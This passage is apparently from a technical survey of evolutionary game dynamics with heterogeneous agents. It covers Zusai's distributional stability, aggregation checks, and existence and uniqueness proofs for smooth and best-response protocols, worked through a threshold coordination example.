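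Zusai's (2018) *Distributional stability and deterministic equilibrium selection under heterogeneous evolutionary dynamics*, marked "very preliminary", uses such failures to choose among equilibria. An aggregate equilibrium is distributionally stable if x̄ converges to it from every state with a nearby x̄, regardless of which types play which strategies. The main tool is a critical mass, a value of x̄ at which the share falls for every arrangement of types, or rises for every arrangement. Zusai gives 0.1 as a critical mass for falling participation in the example above. This appears to be a mistake, since participation can still rise from 0.1 if the participants are all close to indifferent and the people with the worst outside options are still out. The paper's own condition holds only up to about 0.035. Participation in the example also drops below that level, so the conclusion that it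 collapses is still correct.

Zusai selects an equilibrium by letting the switching rate grow with the gain up to a cap and stay constant beyond it. With a cap of 0, this is the ordinary best response dynamic, and both stable equilibria pass the test. Participation of 0.25 fails once the cap exceeds 1/1600, while participation of 0 passes for any cap because everybody prefers to stay out when fewer than about 2% participate. In symmetric coordination games, the method favours the equilibrium near the risk-dominant one, where people play the strategy that is better when half the population plays each. Neither strategy is better at one half in the threshold example, so the method does not distinguish between everybody playing A and everybody playing B.

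This is more convincing if badly sorted populations occur. Learning tends to sort agents, so something else has to cause the bad sorting. Zusai suggests that rare events could reshuffle types among agents without changing their strategies, but only conjectures that these events would select the same equilibria.

### Before using a representative agent

A modeller who wants to use only the aggregate shares should first check that payoffs depend on nothing else. If users of the messaging service care only about contacts on their own side of the threshold 0.5, the modeller has to track at least two numbers, the share of A-players on each side, even when users are best responders. The modeller should then check whether some types switch faster than others, either because they revise more often or because they have more to gain. If best responders come in two groups that revise at different speeds,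 it is enough to track the strategy shares within each group. But if the switching rate varies continuously with the gain, tracking a few group shares is usually not enough.

Economists have sometimes skipped these checks. Zusai points out that early models of how a monopolist should set prices over time implicitly assumed that changes in demand depend only on its current level. This is correct if consumers follow the best response dynamic, but less plausible if consumers who would save a lot by switching do so sooner than those who would save little.

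The resulting error can be invisible at first. Suppose that 60% of every type play A, that agents follow the Smith protocol, and that the modeller assumes that every type always plays A at the aggregate rate. The predicted growth of 0.0333 is right at the start. But the low-threshold agents, who have the most to gain from A, soon switch, and the remaining B-players are less eager. At time 3 the modeller predicts that about 75% play A, while the full equation gives about 71%. (Replacing a population of Q-learners with a single learner who has their average value estimates causes a similar problem.)

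A better test is to run the simulation twice from the same aggregate share. In one run the agents with the lowest thresholds start with A, and in the other the agents with the highest thresholds do. After half a unit of time, the shares are about 0.60 and 0.64 under the Smith protocol, while both are 0.64 under best responses. With 10,000 agents, random variation in the second run has a standard deviation of about 0.0025, so the gap of 0.04 is easy to see. The standard deviation rises to about 0.025 with 100 agents, and the modeller would have to average many runs.

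Another sign is that x̄ moves when it starts at an equilibrium value. Zusai proves that it stays there only if the switching rates of the agents who want to join a strategy have the same distribution as those of the agents who want to leave it. In the threshold example under the Smith protocol, x̄ stays at 0.5 if half of every type play A. If instead the A-players are those with thresholds between 0.35 and 0.65, x̄ initially rises at a rate of 0.0375, because the B-players who want to switch have more to gain than the A-players who do. This is useful for someone with only aggregate data, such as a transport agency that counts the cars on each road but does not track them. If the counts keep changing after random variation has averaged out, drivers may still be sorting themselves. Some drivers may be on the wrong road even when the counts are steady, because steady counts mean only that the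 flows between roads balance.

Even when aggregation works, the shares do not show who plays what. Ely and Sandholm point out that in an auction, the distribution of bids is not enough to tell whether the outcome is efficient, because that depends on which bidders placed the high bids. In the threshold example with 60% playing A, the average payoff is 0.132 if the A-players have the lowest thresholds, 0.06 if they are 60% of every type, and −0.012 if they have the highest thresholds. Under best responses, x̄ follows the same path in all three populations, so a modeller cannot use the reduced equation to distinguish them. The gap between the highest and lowest average payoffs shrinks from 0.144 to 0.053 after one unit of time, because all three populations move toward the same targets. A modeller who knows who played what at the start can work out who plays what later by solving for x̄ first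 and then for each type separately.

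## Proving existence and uniqueness when agents respond continuously

When the aggregate shares are not enough, the modeller must solve the equation for all types at once. Under the Smith, logit and Brown–von Neumann–Nash protocols, a small change in an agent's payoffs changes its switching rates only a little. Zusai proves that a population of such agents has exactly one trajectory from every starting distribution if two conditions hold across types.

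### Conditions on payoffs and switching rates

The theorem measures the distance between two populations by total variation, which adds up all differences in mass:

‖X − Y‖ = ∫ ∑_s |x_s(θ) − y_s(θ)| μ(dθ).

If 1% of the population switches from strategy B to strategy A, the distance is 0.02, because A gains 0.01 and B loses 0.01. The largest possible distance is 2, which occurs when no type uses any of the same strategies in both populations.

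Individual switching rates must be Lipschitz continuous in payoffs, with constant L_ρ. This constant is 1 for the Smith protocol and 1/(4η) for logit agents with two strategies and noise η, which gives 2.5 when η = 0.1.

The first condition across types is that, for almost every type θ, moving the population by some distance changes that type's payoffs by at most a constant L_F(θ) times the distance. These constants may differ between types and need not have an upper limit, but their average L̄_F must be finite. The second condition is that no agent switches from one strategy to another at a rate above a bound ρ̄ shared by all types.

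With finitely many types, both conditions hold if each type's payoffs are Lipschitz continuous. They also hold in the threshold example under the Smith protocol. Moving 1% of the population from B to A changes the strategy distribution by a distance of 0.02 and raises every type's payoff from A by 0.01, so L_F(θ) = 1/2. The largest possible gain from switching is 0.8, which type 0.2 gets by switching to A when everybody else plays A, and type 0.8 gets by switching to B when nobody else plays A, so ρ̄ = 0.8.

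### Bounding the change in velocity

The main step is to show that nearby populations have nearby velocities. Take two populations X and Y, and consider the agents of type θ who switch from r to s. They form a flow x_r ρ_rs in X and y_r ρ′_rs in Y, where ρ′ denotes the rates in Y. The difference between the flows is

x_r ρ_rs − y_r ρ′_rs = x_r (ρ_rs − ρ′_rs) + (x_r − y_r) ρ′_rs.

The first term comes from the same agents facing different payoffs and is at most x_r L_ρ L_F(θ) ‖X − Y‖. The second comes from a different number of agents switching at the same rate and is at most ρ̄ |x_r − y_r|.

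Every flow counts twice, as a departure from r and as an arrival at s, and with S strategies there are S − 1 places to go from each. Since the shares x_r add up to 1, the velocities of type θ in the two populations differ in total by at most

2(S − 1) [L_ρ L_F(θ) ‖X − Y‖ + ρ̄ ∑_r |x_r(θ) − y_r(θ)|].

Averaging over types turns the last sum into ‖X − Y‖, which gives the main inequality:

‖V(X) − V(Y)‖ ≤ L ‖X − Y‖, with L = 2(S − 1)(L_ρ L̄_F + ρ̄).

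Zusai's own constant is larger, 2S²(L_ρ L̄_F + L_ρ + ρ̄). Part of the increase comes from looser counting, and the extra L_ρ covers protocols such as imitation, where an agent's switching rates also depend on the shares within its type.

Sensitivity only needs to have a finite average across types, because all types react to the same change in the population. A few types can therefore be very sensitive. The switching rates need a single bound that holds for every type, because the differences |x_r(θ) − y_r(θ)| could all occur among the types that switch fastest.

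### A Lipschitz constant for the threshold example

With S = 2, L_ρ = 1, L̄_F = 1/2 and ρ̄ = 0.8, the formula gives L = 2.6. Working directly with the velocity

x′(θ) = (1 − x(θ)) [x̄ − θ]₊ − x(θ) [θ − x̄]₊

gives a better constant. Changing x̄ alone changes this velocity by at most the change in x̄. Changing x(θ) alone changes it by |x̄ − θ|, which is at most 0.8, times the change in x(θ). The average over types of the change in x(θ) is at least as large as the change in x̄, so L = 1.8 is enough.

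Even this adds two worst cases that cannot occur together. All types respond fully to a change in x̄ only if every agent wants to switch, which happens only when x̄ = 0.5 and the types above 0.5 play A. In that state, no agent would gain more than 0.3 by switching. Checking the other states shows that the smallest constant that works is 1.3.

The exponential bound on how fast two trajectories separate carries over to total variation, because the distance between them grows by at most L ‖X − Y‖ dt in a short time dt:

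‖X(t) − Y(t)‖ ≤ e^(Lt) ‖X(0) − Y(0)‖.

Two populations that start 0.02 apart are therefore at most 0.073 apart at time 1 if L = 1.3, and at most 0.27 apart if L = 2.6. Zusai's general formula gives L = 18.4, and the resulting bound exceeds the maximum distance of 2 after a quarter of a unit of time. Any finite L is enough to prove existence, but modellers who want to know how much an error in the starting data matters should calculate L for their own model. Even the smallest valid L describes a worst case. For example, if 60% of every type play A in one population and 61% in the other, the distance between them initially grows at a rate of only 0.3 times its size.

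### From the inequality to a trajectory

The Picard–Lindelöf argument repeatedly replaces one guessed path with another, but here a new guess may not consist of distributions. Suppose nobody of type 0.7 plays A at the start, but the guessed path has some of them playing A while x̄ is 0.6. These agents want to leave A, so the share of type 0.7 playing A has a negative velocity along the guess. The next guess starts with this share at 0 and follows these velocities, so the share becomes negative.

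Zusai therefore works in the larger space of signed measures, which can assign negative as well as positive mass to a strategy and a set of types. This space also contains velocities, which are positive for strategies gaining agents and negative for those losing them. With total variation as the measure of length, it is a Banach space, which means that its members can be added and rescaled, and that any sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to each other has a limit in the space. The proof uses this last property to show that the sequence of guesses has a limit.

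The equation must now define a velocity for every signed measure, including those that describe no population. Unlike a joint strategy distribution, a signed measure may have nonzero mass at a single type. By the Lebesgue decomposition theorem, every signed measure is the sum of a part with a density over types and a part concentrated on types whose total mass in the population is zero. Zusai computes the velocity from the first part and ignores the second. The density could still be very large, which might make payoffs and switching rates very large too, so Zusai truncates it to lie between −3 and 3. The number 3 is arbitrary, and truncation doesn't change genuine shares because they lie between 0 and 1.

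Dropping the lumps never increases the distance between two measures, and truncation increases it by at most a fixed factor. The main inequality therefore still holds in the larger space, possibly with a larger constant. The Picard–Lindelöf theorem then gives exactly one trajectory from each starting point, defined for all time.

It remains to show that a trajectory that starts at a genuine distribution never leaves the set of distributions, a property known as forward invariance. This follows from the way agents flow between strategies, and the bound on switching rates makes it possible to check it with small steps. During a step of length h, departures remove at most a fraction h(S − 1)ρ̄ of the agents playing any strategy, so

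x_s(θ) + h x_s′(θ) ≥ x_s(θ) [1 − h(S − 1)ρ̄].

The right side is nonnegative if h is at most 1/((S − 1)ρ̄), which is 1.25 in the threshold example, so a step-by-step approximation with steps shorter than this bound consists of distributions. As the steps shrink, the approximation converges to the trajectory in total variation. Limits in total variation preserve both the property of being a distribution and the mix of types, so the trajectory also consists of distributions with the same mix.

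The invented velocities outside the set therefore don't affect the result. The set can't contain a second trajectory either, because that would also be a second trajectory in the larger space. In the 2021 version, Zusai shortens the proof by adapting a theorem of Ely and Sandholm that works with the functions x_s(θ) directly. Lumps never arise in this version because the starting distribution and all the velocities have densities.

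### What can go wrong without the conditions

Zusai warns that a common Lipschitz constant for payoffs does not guarantee bounded switching rates. Suppose thresholds have no upper limit and agents follow the Smith protocol. A change in x̄ still affects all types' payoffs equally, but an A-player with threshold 1,000 switches to B at a rate of almost 1,000. If two populations differ only in which strategy these agents play, the distance between their velocities is about 1,000 times the distance between the populations, and this ratio grows without bound as the threshold rises.

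Suppose that all thresholds are above 1, that a fraction 1/√z of them exceed z, and that everyone starts with A. About 1.8% of the population has left A by time 0.0001, and 16% by time 0.01. The initial velocity is infinite, so no trajectory in Zusai's sense starts from this state.

The equations for the individual types still have exactly one joint solution. Fast switching makes a type's share forget its starting value quickly, so it pulls two solutions together instead of driving them apart. The gap between two solutions can grow only through x̄, at a rate of at most 1 times its size, whatever the thresholds are. Bounded rates are thus a sufficient condition, and a modeller whose type distribution has a long tail may be able to do without them. (The same argument improves the exponential bound for the original threshold example from e^(1.3t) to e^t.)

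When the average sensitivity is infinite, the equation can have more than one solution from the same starting point. Suppose users of a messaging service get kx̄ from joining and 0 from staying out, where x̄ is the fraction who have joined. Each user's k is at least 1, and a fraction 1/√K of users have k above K, so the average k is infinite. Users switch at a rate equal to their gain, capped at 1. If nobody has joined, nobody gains by joining, so the service can stay empty forever. But while almost everybody is still out, users join at a total rate of about 2√x̄ − x̄. As with the equation x′ = √x, this allows a second solution that leaves 0 immediately, in which about 0.9% of users have joined by time 0.1.

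When types differ in their learning rules, Zusai requires a common Lipschitz constant for all the rules and a common bound on their rates. For example, suppose logit agents all have threshold 0.5 but have noise levels ranging from 0 to 0.1. Each agent's rule is Lipschitz continuous, but the constant 1/(4η) grows without limit as the noise η approaches 0. If noise levels are uniformly distributed, a small deviation d of x̄ from one half grows at a rate of order d log(1/d). This violates the Lipschitz condition but still allows only one solution, like Cortés's velocity −x log x. If very low noise is more common, so that a fraction √(10z) of agents have noise below z, the deviation grows at a rate proportional to √d. A population in which half play A can then stay there, move toward A or move toward B, as a population of identical best responders can.

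When payoffs jump, a classical solution may not exist even if all agents respond smoothly to them. Suppose a regulator adds 0.1 to the payoff from A when fewer than half the population play it and subtracts 0.1 otherwise. If half of every type play A and agents follow the Smith protocol, A's share falls at a rate of 0.05. Once it is below one half, though, it rises at 0.05, so no classical solution starts from this state. Giving types different thresholds for switching does not help, because the regulator changes everybody's payoffs at the same moment. Different thresholds do help when payoffs are continuous and only the agents' responses jump, as with best responders. For them, Zusai adds a third condition on how many types change their preferred strategy at once.

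### Total variation and weak convergence

Total variation is a strict measure of distance. Suppose the thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 are divided into narrow bands, and everyone in alternate bands plays A while everyone in the remaining bands plays B. This population is at distance 1 from one in which half of every type plays A, however narrow the bands are. Yet an observer who cannot measure thresholds precisely would find the two hard to tell apart.

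The banded populations do converge weakly to the evenly mixed one as the bands get narrower. A sequence of distributions converges weakly if the average of every bounded, continuous function of type and strategy converges. In the Prokhorov metric, which measures distance in this sense, two populations are close if a small shift in types and a small change in mass turn one into the other. With bands of width 0.01, the banded population is at most 0.01 from the evenly mixed one.

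The set of joint strategy distributions is compact under weak convergence, so every sequence of distributions has a subsequence that converges to a distribution in the set. This fails in total variation, where the banded populations have no convergent subsequence. Compactness matters for long-run results because it ensures that a trajectory keeps returning close to at least one distribution, which is a candidate for where the population settles. But the existence proof requires a Banach space, and the space of signed measures is not one under a distance that measures weak convergence. Zusai therefore proves existence in total variation and stability under weak convergence. Mukherjee (2025), in *On Perturbed Best Response Learning and Equilibrium Selection*, likewise uses total variation to construct trajectories and weak convergence to find their rest points.

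In general, weak convergence determines the limits of the aggregate shares and of the average behaviour over a range of types, but it doesn't guarantee that each type's behaviour converges. If almost every type plays a single strategy in the limit, however, weak convergence implies convergence in total variation. For example, if types below 0.5 play A in the limit and types above 0.5 play B, then the fraction of each group playing the other strategy must go to zero. Weak convergence to any equilibrium of the threshold example is therefore also convergence in total variation.

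### Rest points and long-run behaviour

Existence and uniqueness do not establish where a trajectory goes or whether the population has a rest point. Zusai proves that the population is at rest exactly when it is in equilibrium, provided that under the protocol each type's strategy shares stop changing exactly when all agents of that type play best responses. The Smith protocol meets this condition, but logit choice and imitation do not.

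An equilibrium exists if the average size of payoffs is finite and changes in the population that are small in the weak sense have uniformly small effects on all types' payoffs. The proof, which again needs compactness, assigns to each distribution the set of distributions that are best responses to it, then uses a fixed-point theorem to find one that is a best response to itself.

Zusai's convergence result is for potential games. In the threshold example, the function that generates the payoffs is

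f(X) = x̄²/2 − ∫ θ x(θ) μ(dθ),

since raising x(θ) slightly raises f in proportion to x̄ − θ, which is the gain to type θ from playing A. Under the Smith protocol, every switch increases f, and f rises at a rate equal to the average squared gain available to the agents. It stops rising only when nobody can gain. Zusai shows that, for any protocol that moves each type's shares toward higher payoffs in this way, every trajectory approaches the set of rest points. Strict local maxima of f are asymptotically stable, and an isolated rest point can be asymptotically stable only if it is a strict local maximum.

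In the threshold example, f is 0 when everybody plays A and when nobody does, and −0.05 at the equilibrium where the types below 0.5 play A. If the A-players are the fraction m with the lowest thresholds, f is −0.2m(1 − m), which is lowest at m = 0.5. The middle equilibrium is therefore not a local maximum, and it is unstable under both the Smith protocol and best responses. Once f rises above −0.05, the population must end up with everybody playing the same strategy. Which strategy that is cannot be predicted from f, because f is 0 in both cases.

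These results can be applied to pricing. To maximise total payoffs, a planner can set a charge for each strategy equal to the harm an additional user does to others, and adjust it as the aggregate shares change. Sandholm showed for finitely many types that total payoffs then become the potential function, and Zusai extends the result to a continuum. If users harm each other, as on a congested road, there is a single optimum and the population reaches it from any start. The planner doesn't need to know the drivers' types or switching rules. This may fail when users benefit each other. In the threshold example, the charge becomes a subsidy of x̄ to each A-player. The average payoff before subsidies would be 0.5 if everybody played A, but if nobody plays A at the start, the subsidy is zero and nobody switches.

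Outside potential games, existence may be all that the theorem offers. In some versions of rock-paper-scissors, for example, the unique trajectory cycles forever.

### Regularised best responses

Mukherjee and Roy (2025), in *Regularized Bayesian best response learning in finite games*, study a large family of smooth protocols with many types and finitely many strategies. An agent of type θ chooses the probabilities y = (y_1, ..., y_S) that maximise

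∑_s y_s π_s(θ) − ε v(y).

The function v, called a regulariser, is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some minimum amount in every direction. It penalises certain mixtures of strategies, typically the most lopsided ones, and ε sets the weight of the penalty. The curvature ensures that there is exactly one best mixture β(π(θ)), even when several strategies have the same payoff. The shares of each type then move toward it:

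x_s′(θ) = β_s(π(θ)) − x_s(θ).

If v is the Shannon entropy term ∑ y_s log y_s, this is the logit rule. Other regularisers change how often agents err. When 60% of the population play A and ε = 0.1, an agent with threshold 0.3 chooses A with probability 0.95 under the Shannon regulariser. The probability is 0.85 under the Tsallis regulariser with parameter 0.5, which uses square roots of the probabilities instead of their logarithms. It is 0.77 under the Burg regulariser, −∑ log y_s, which penalises small probabilities most heavily.

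Mukherjee and Roy prove that the dynamic has a unique solution from every starting state and that the solution depends continuously on that state. When payoffs meet Zusai's condition, this also follows from Zusai's theorem. The rates are probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1. If the curvature of v is at least γ, the best mixture changes by at most 1/(εγ) times the change in payoffs. This constant grows without limit as ε goes to 0, so the argument does not apply to exact best responses.

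The paper also shows that a rest point exists if payoffs are continuous under weak convergence, and that these rest points approximate equilibria of the original game as ε goes to 0. Mukherjee, whose thesis includes the paper as a chapter, explains that the approximation requires the regulariser to satisfy one of two conditions in addition to strong convexity. The first is that choices concentrate on the best strategies as ε goes to 0, which the Shannon regulariser satisfies. The second is a mild form of continuity, which the Tsallis and Burg regularisers satisfy.

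In the threshold example with the Shannon regulariser and ε = 0.1, the share playing A at the rest points is about 0.027, 0.5 and 0.973, compared with 0, 0.5 and 1 in the original game. With ε = 0.05, the lowest share falls to 0.0016.

Mukherjee and Roy also prove convergence results for potential games with many types and for negative semidefinite games, such as congestion games, in which strategies tend to become less attractive as more agents adopt them. The threshold example is a potential game but not a negative semidefinite one, since A becomes more attractive as its share rises. To prove convergence, Mukherjee and Roy look for sets of states that trajectories never leave and that are compact even in the strong sense, whereas Zusai relies on weak compactness.

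## Proving them when agents switch only to best responses

The proof for smooth protocols does not cover agents who switch only to best responses, because an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can reverse such an agent's choice. If all agents reverse their choices at the same moment, the velocity of the whole population jumps, and several trajectories may leave the same state. The velocity can still be Lipschitz continuous if different types reverse their choices at different moments, so that only a few agents do so at a time.

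### Identical agents

If every agent in the threshold example has threshold 0.5 and revises at rate 1, the velocity of A's share jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 as the share passes one half. At exactly one half the agents are indifferent, and every velocity in between is possible. For any number of strategies, the best response dynamic of identical agents is the differential inclusion

x′ ∈ BR(x) − x,

where x lists the strategy shares and BR(x) contains every distribution that puts weight only on best responses to x. A solution is a Lipschitz continuous path, possibly with kinks, whose velocity belongs to the allowed set at almost every time.

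At least one solution starts from each state. This follows from a general theorem on differential inclusions, which requires the set of allowed velocities at each state to be nonempty, closed, bounded and convex (any weighted average of two allowed velocities is also allowed). The sets must also be upper semicontinuous, which here means that if a sequence of states converges, and velocities allowed at those states converge too, then the limiting velocity is allowed at the limiting state.

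Solutions need not be unique. A population that starts at 0.5 can stay there or leave in either direction at any time, so at time 1 the share can have any value from 0.18 to 0.82. A tie-breaking rule would not make the prediction more reliable, because the prediction would then depend on the rule. *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* uses an inclusion partly because one inclusion covers every such rule.

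If the agents instead prefer the rarer strategy, the velocity jumps by the same amount at one half, but each starting share has only one solution. A share of 0.7 falls along 0.7e^(−t), reaches 0.5 at time 0.34 and stays there, with half of the revising agents choosing each strategy. It cannot leave because the velocity on either side points back toward 0.5. Uniqueness therefore depends on whether trajectories near the jump move away from it or toward it.

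### Cycles through a Nash equilibrium

With two strategies and identical agents, no trajectory can arrive at a repelling point from elsewhere, so a modeller might dismiss the problem as one that affects a single unlucky start. Hofbauer's 1995 game shows that this is wrong with three strategies. Ely and Sandholm (2001), in *Evolution with Diverse Preferences*, reproduce its payoffs:

| Own strategy | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
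|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

The game has three symmetric Nash equilibria: everyone plays strategy 1; 80% play 1 and 20% play 3; or a third of the population plays each strategy. At equal thirds, every strategy earns 2/3. If revising agents then choose the three strategies equally often, the population stays where it is. But they could also choose strategy 1 80% of the time and strategy 3 20% of the time, which would move the population in a straight line toward the equilibrium with those shares. Strategies 1 and 3 remain tied for best along the way.

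At any point on this line, all revising agents can begin to choose 3. That breaks the tie in favour of 3, because 3 earns more against 3 than 1 does. But strategy 2 earns 5 against 3, so its payoff rises to match that of 3 as more agents play 3. The tie between 2 and 3 attracts trajectories, because strategy 3 would become better if too many agents chose 2, and vice versa. The population therefore moves along this tie, with five eighths of the revising agents choosing 2 and the rest choosing 3, until strategy 1 earns as much as the other two, which happens exactly at equal thirds. The population is then back at the equilibrium and can leave again.

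For example, if the population goes halfway along the first line before turning, the circuit takes about 1.22 units of time, and the share playing 1 rises from 33% to 57% and returns to 33%. An earlier turn gives a shorter circuit. The population can also pause at the equilibrium for any length of time, or leave it for good and move toward everybody playing 1. If the population instead starts at any state where 3 is the only best response, it reaches the equilibrium of equal thirds in finite time, and after that the model no longer determines what it does.

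Changing the payoffs slightly would not remove the cycles. Ely and Sandholm note that all payoff matrices close to this one give qualitatively similar dynamics. They also cite a 1992 result by Matsui, which implies that an equilibrium in which every strategy is used has only one solution starting from it only if it is the game's unique symmetric equilibrium.

### Two conditions on the distribution of types

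Changing everybody's payoffs in the same way does not help, but letting payoffs differ between agents does. At any given state, very few payoff functions produce an exact tie. If types are spread over many payoff functions, the indifferent agents have total mass zero, and it makes no difference what they choose. The inclusion then becomes an equation,

x′(θ) = b(θ, x̄) − x(θ),

where b(θ, x̄) is the best response of type θ to the aggregate shares.

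Ely and Sandholm state two conditions for this to work. The first is that, for every x̄, the types with more than one best response have total mass zero. The second is that b is Lipschitz continuous when the change in best responses is averaged over types:

∫ ∑_s |b_s(θ, x̄) − b_s(θ, ȳ)| μ(dθ) ≤ K ∑_s |x̄_s − ȳ_s|.

A type that changes its best response from B to A contributes 2 to the sum on the left, and a type that keeps its best response contributes 0, so the left side is twice the mass of the types that change.

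In the threshold example, a rise in the share from 0.50 to 0.53 changes the best response of the types between those values, who make up 5% of the population. The left side is 0.10. A's aggregate share rises by 0.03 and B's falls by 0.03, for a total change of 0.06, so the ratio is 5/3. This ratio is the same for any two shares between 0.2 and 0.8, and smaller outside that range, so K = 5/3 is enough.

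The average over types is the L1 norm, which is also the total variation distance between joint strategy distributions. Two best responses are close in this norm if few types switch between them. Closeness in the L∞ norm requires every type's behaviour to change only a little, because that norm takes the largest difference for any type (ignoring sets of types with mass zero). Under L∞, the best responses at 0.50 and 0.53 are at distance 2, because some types have switched completely. The distance is still 2 if the share moves from 0.50 to 0.500001. The velocity is therefore discontinuous in L∞, and the standard existence theorems do not apply.

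Agents must differ in when they switch, and different payoffs don't guarantee this. Suppose an agent gets k(x̄ − 0.5) from A and 0 from B, with k spread uniformly between 1 and 2. No two types have the same payoff function, but they all become indifferent at x̄ = 0.5, so there are as many solutions starting from that point as there would be if the agents were identical.

The first condition is not enough either. Suppose thresholds range from 0.25 to 0.75 but cluster around 0.5, so that a fraction √d of the agents have thresholds between 0.5 and 0.5 + d, and the same fraction between 0.5 − d and 0.5. No single threshold has positive mass, so ties never matter. But if the share exceeds 0.5 by d, then d grows at rate √d − d, which is not Lipschitz continuous at 0. Starting from 0.5, the share can stay there, rise immediately along 0.5 + (1 − e^(−t/2))² to about 0.65 by time 1, or fall by the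 same amount.

### Which distributions of payoffs qualify

Ely and Sandholm show that both conditions hold in two common settings. In the first, agents meet in random pairs and each has its own payoff matrix. The conditions hold here if the distribution of matrices has a bounded density and the payoffs are bounded.

An agent prefers strategy i to strategy j at the aggregate shares x if d · x > 0, where d is the difference between rows i and j of its matrix. Its preference is reversed at y if d · y < 0. The vectors d that satisfy both conditions form a wedge between two planes, one perpendicular to x and the other to y. The angle of this wedge is at most proportional to the distance between x and y. If the vectors d have a bounded density on a bounded region, the mass of agents inside the wedge is also at most proportional to that distance.

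In the second setting, all agents share one Lipschitz continuous payoff function F, and each adds its own fixed bias θ_s to the payoff from strategy s. The biases must have a bounded density, together with one of three properties: the biases are bounded, they are independent across strategies, or the difference between the biases for any two strategies has a bounded density. The proof relies on the last property, which each of the other two implies.

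An agent changes from i to j only if θ_j − θ_i lies between F_i(x) − F_j(x) and F_i(y) − F_j(y). If F has Lipschitz constant L_F, this interval has length at most 2L_F times the distance between x and y. If the density of θ_j − θ_i is at most M, the mass of agents who change from i to j is at most 2M·L_F times that distance. Summing these bounds over all pairs of strategies gives the constant K.

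Assuming only that the biases have a bounded joint density would not be enough. Suppose an agent's bias for A is a number z, exponentially distributed with mean 1, and its bias for B is larger by an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and e^(−z). The joint density of the two biases is 1 wherever it is positive. But the agents with large biases are all nearly indifferent between the two strategies, and the density of the difference at d is log(1/d), which grows without limit as d goes to 0.

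### The existence theorem

Under the two conditions, the velocity is Lipschitz continuous in L1 with a constant of at most K + 1, so the Picard–Lindelöf argument applies. Ely and Sandholm prove that exactly one solution starts from each type-conditional distribution, that it remains a distribution at all later times, and that the distance between two solutions grows at most exponentially. The rest points are exactly the Bayesian equilibria, in which almost every agent plays a best response to the aggregate shares.

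The theorem concerns L1 solutions. The velocity has to describe the change in behaviour on average over types, but an individual type's share need not have a derivative at every time, and it usually has a kink when the type's best response changes. Solutions that differ only on a set of types with mass zero count as the same, and this set can differ from moment to moment. A type's share can even jump about haphazardly while the population as a whole moves smoothly. Ely and Sandholm show that any solution can be modified, without changing it in the L1 sense, so that the shares of almost all types move continuously.

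They need this fact to prove that shares never become negative. They first extend the velocity to impossible states by replacing each type's shares with the nearest genuine distribution. Suppose that, under this extended equation, the share playing A were negative for some types at time u. For each of these types, consider the last earlier time at which the share was not negative. The share moves continuously, so it was zero then. Between that time and u, nobody of that type plays A in the replacement distribution, so nobody can leave A and the share's velocity cannot be negative. The share therefore cannot have fallen below zero.

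For best responders who revise at rate 1, a formula shows the same thing more directly:

x_t(θ) = e^(−t) x_0(θ) + ∫_0^t e^(−(t−u)) b(θ, x̄_u) du.

A type's current behaviour is a weighted average of its initial behaviour and its past best responses. The weights add up to 1, so the result is always a distribution.

Cycles like Hofbauer's are now impossible, because a population that starts in equilibrium has only one solution, which stays there. Ely and Sandholm point out that even slight diversity has this effect. But slight diversity does not make prediction much easier. If thresholds are uniform between 0.49 and 0.51, a gap between the share and one half initially grows as e^(49t). Populations that start at 0.4999 and 0.5001 reach 0.49 and 0.51 by time 0.1, then go to opposite extremes. Each start has only one trajectory, but someone who measures the share to the nearest tenth of a percent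 could not tell which of the two the population is on.

### The solution for the threshold example

When thresholds are spread from 0.2 to 0.8, the gap between the aggregate share and 0.5 grows much more slowly, as e^(2t/3), until the share reaches 0.2 or 0.8. If the share starts at 0.56, it reaches 0.8 when 0.06e^(2t/3) = 0.3, at t = 2.41. It falls to 0.2 in the same time if it starts at 0.44, and does not move if it starts at 0.5.

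Once we know the path of x̄, we can solve for each type separately. Suppose that 56% of every type play A at the start. Types below 0.56 prefer A throughout, so their share of B-players declines in proportion to e^(−t). Type 0.7 prefers B until x̄ reaches 0.7 at t = 1.81, when only 9% of its agents play A. Its velocity then jumps from −0.09 to 0.91, and by t = 2.41 about 51% play A. Each type between 0.56 and 0.8 changes velocity abruptly at a different time, so the velocity of the population never jumps.

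The general bound on how fast two solutions separate is looser than necessary here. With L = 8/3, it allows the distance between them to grow fourteenfold by time 1. But the term −x(θ) in the velocity pulls any two populations together at rate 1, and only the change in best responses drives them apart, at a rate of at most 5/3. The distance therefore grows no faster than e^(2t/3), which is less than a doubling by time 1. No smaller bound is possible, because the difference in aggregate share can grow at exactly this rate.

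### Switching rates that depend on payoffs

The theorem assumes that all agents revise equally often and that payoffs depend only on aggregate shares. Zusai relaxes both assumptions. Under Zusai's exact optimization protocol, agents still switch only to best responses, but the rate Q_sr(π) of switching from s to the best response r can vary Lipschitz continuously with payoffs. The ordinary best response dynamic has Q = 1. In the tempered version, the rate rises from zero as the gain from switching increases.

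Besides the conditions for smooth protocols, Zusai's Assumption 3 requires a constant L_BR such that, for any two populations X and Y and any two different strategies s and r,

μ(types for which s is a best response in X and r is a best response in Y) ≤ L_BR ‖X − Y‖.

Setting X = Y shows that almost every type must have a unique best response, so this one condition replaces both of Ely and Sandholm's. In the threshold example, L_BR is 5/6 because a move of 0.06 in total variation can change the best responses of at most 5% of the agents. When agents share a payoff function and differ in their biases, the condition holds if the differences between biases have bounded densities, as in the second setting above.

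To bound the change in velocity between X and Y, one can divide the types into two groups. Types with the same best response in both populations change their switching rates only gradually, so the argument for smooth protocols covers them. If a type's best response differs between X and Y, its velocity can change by up to 4ρ̄, where ρ̄ is the highest possible switching rate. With S strategies, the mass of such types is at most S(S − 1)L_BR‖X − Y‖, so they add at most 4ρ̄S(S − 1)L_BR to the Lipschitz constant. The velocity therefore remains Lipschitz, and exactly one trajectory leaves each starting distribution.

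The extension covers messaging-service users who care only about contacts on their own side of the 0.5 threshold. Payoffs then depend on two shares instead of one. L_BR doubles to 5/3 because a given number of switches within one side changes that side's share twice as much as it changes the overall share.

With only two strategies, tempering can replace diversity, because it removes the jump in each agent's switching rate. Even if all agents have threshold 0.5, the equation for a population of tempered best responders that starts at one half has only one solution, which stays at one half. With three strategies, tempering may leave some jumps, and the proof needs Assumption 3 again.

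### Finitely many types

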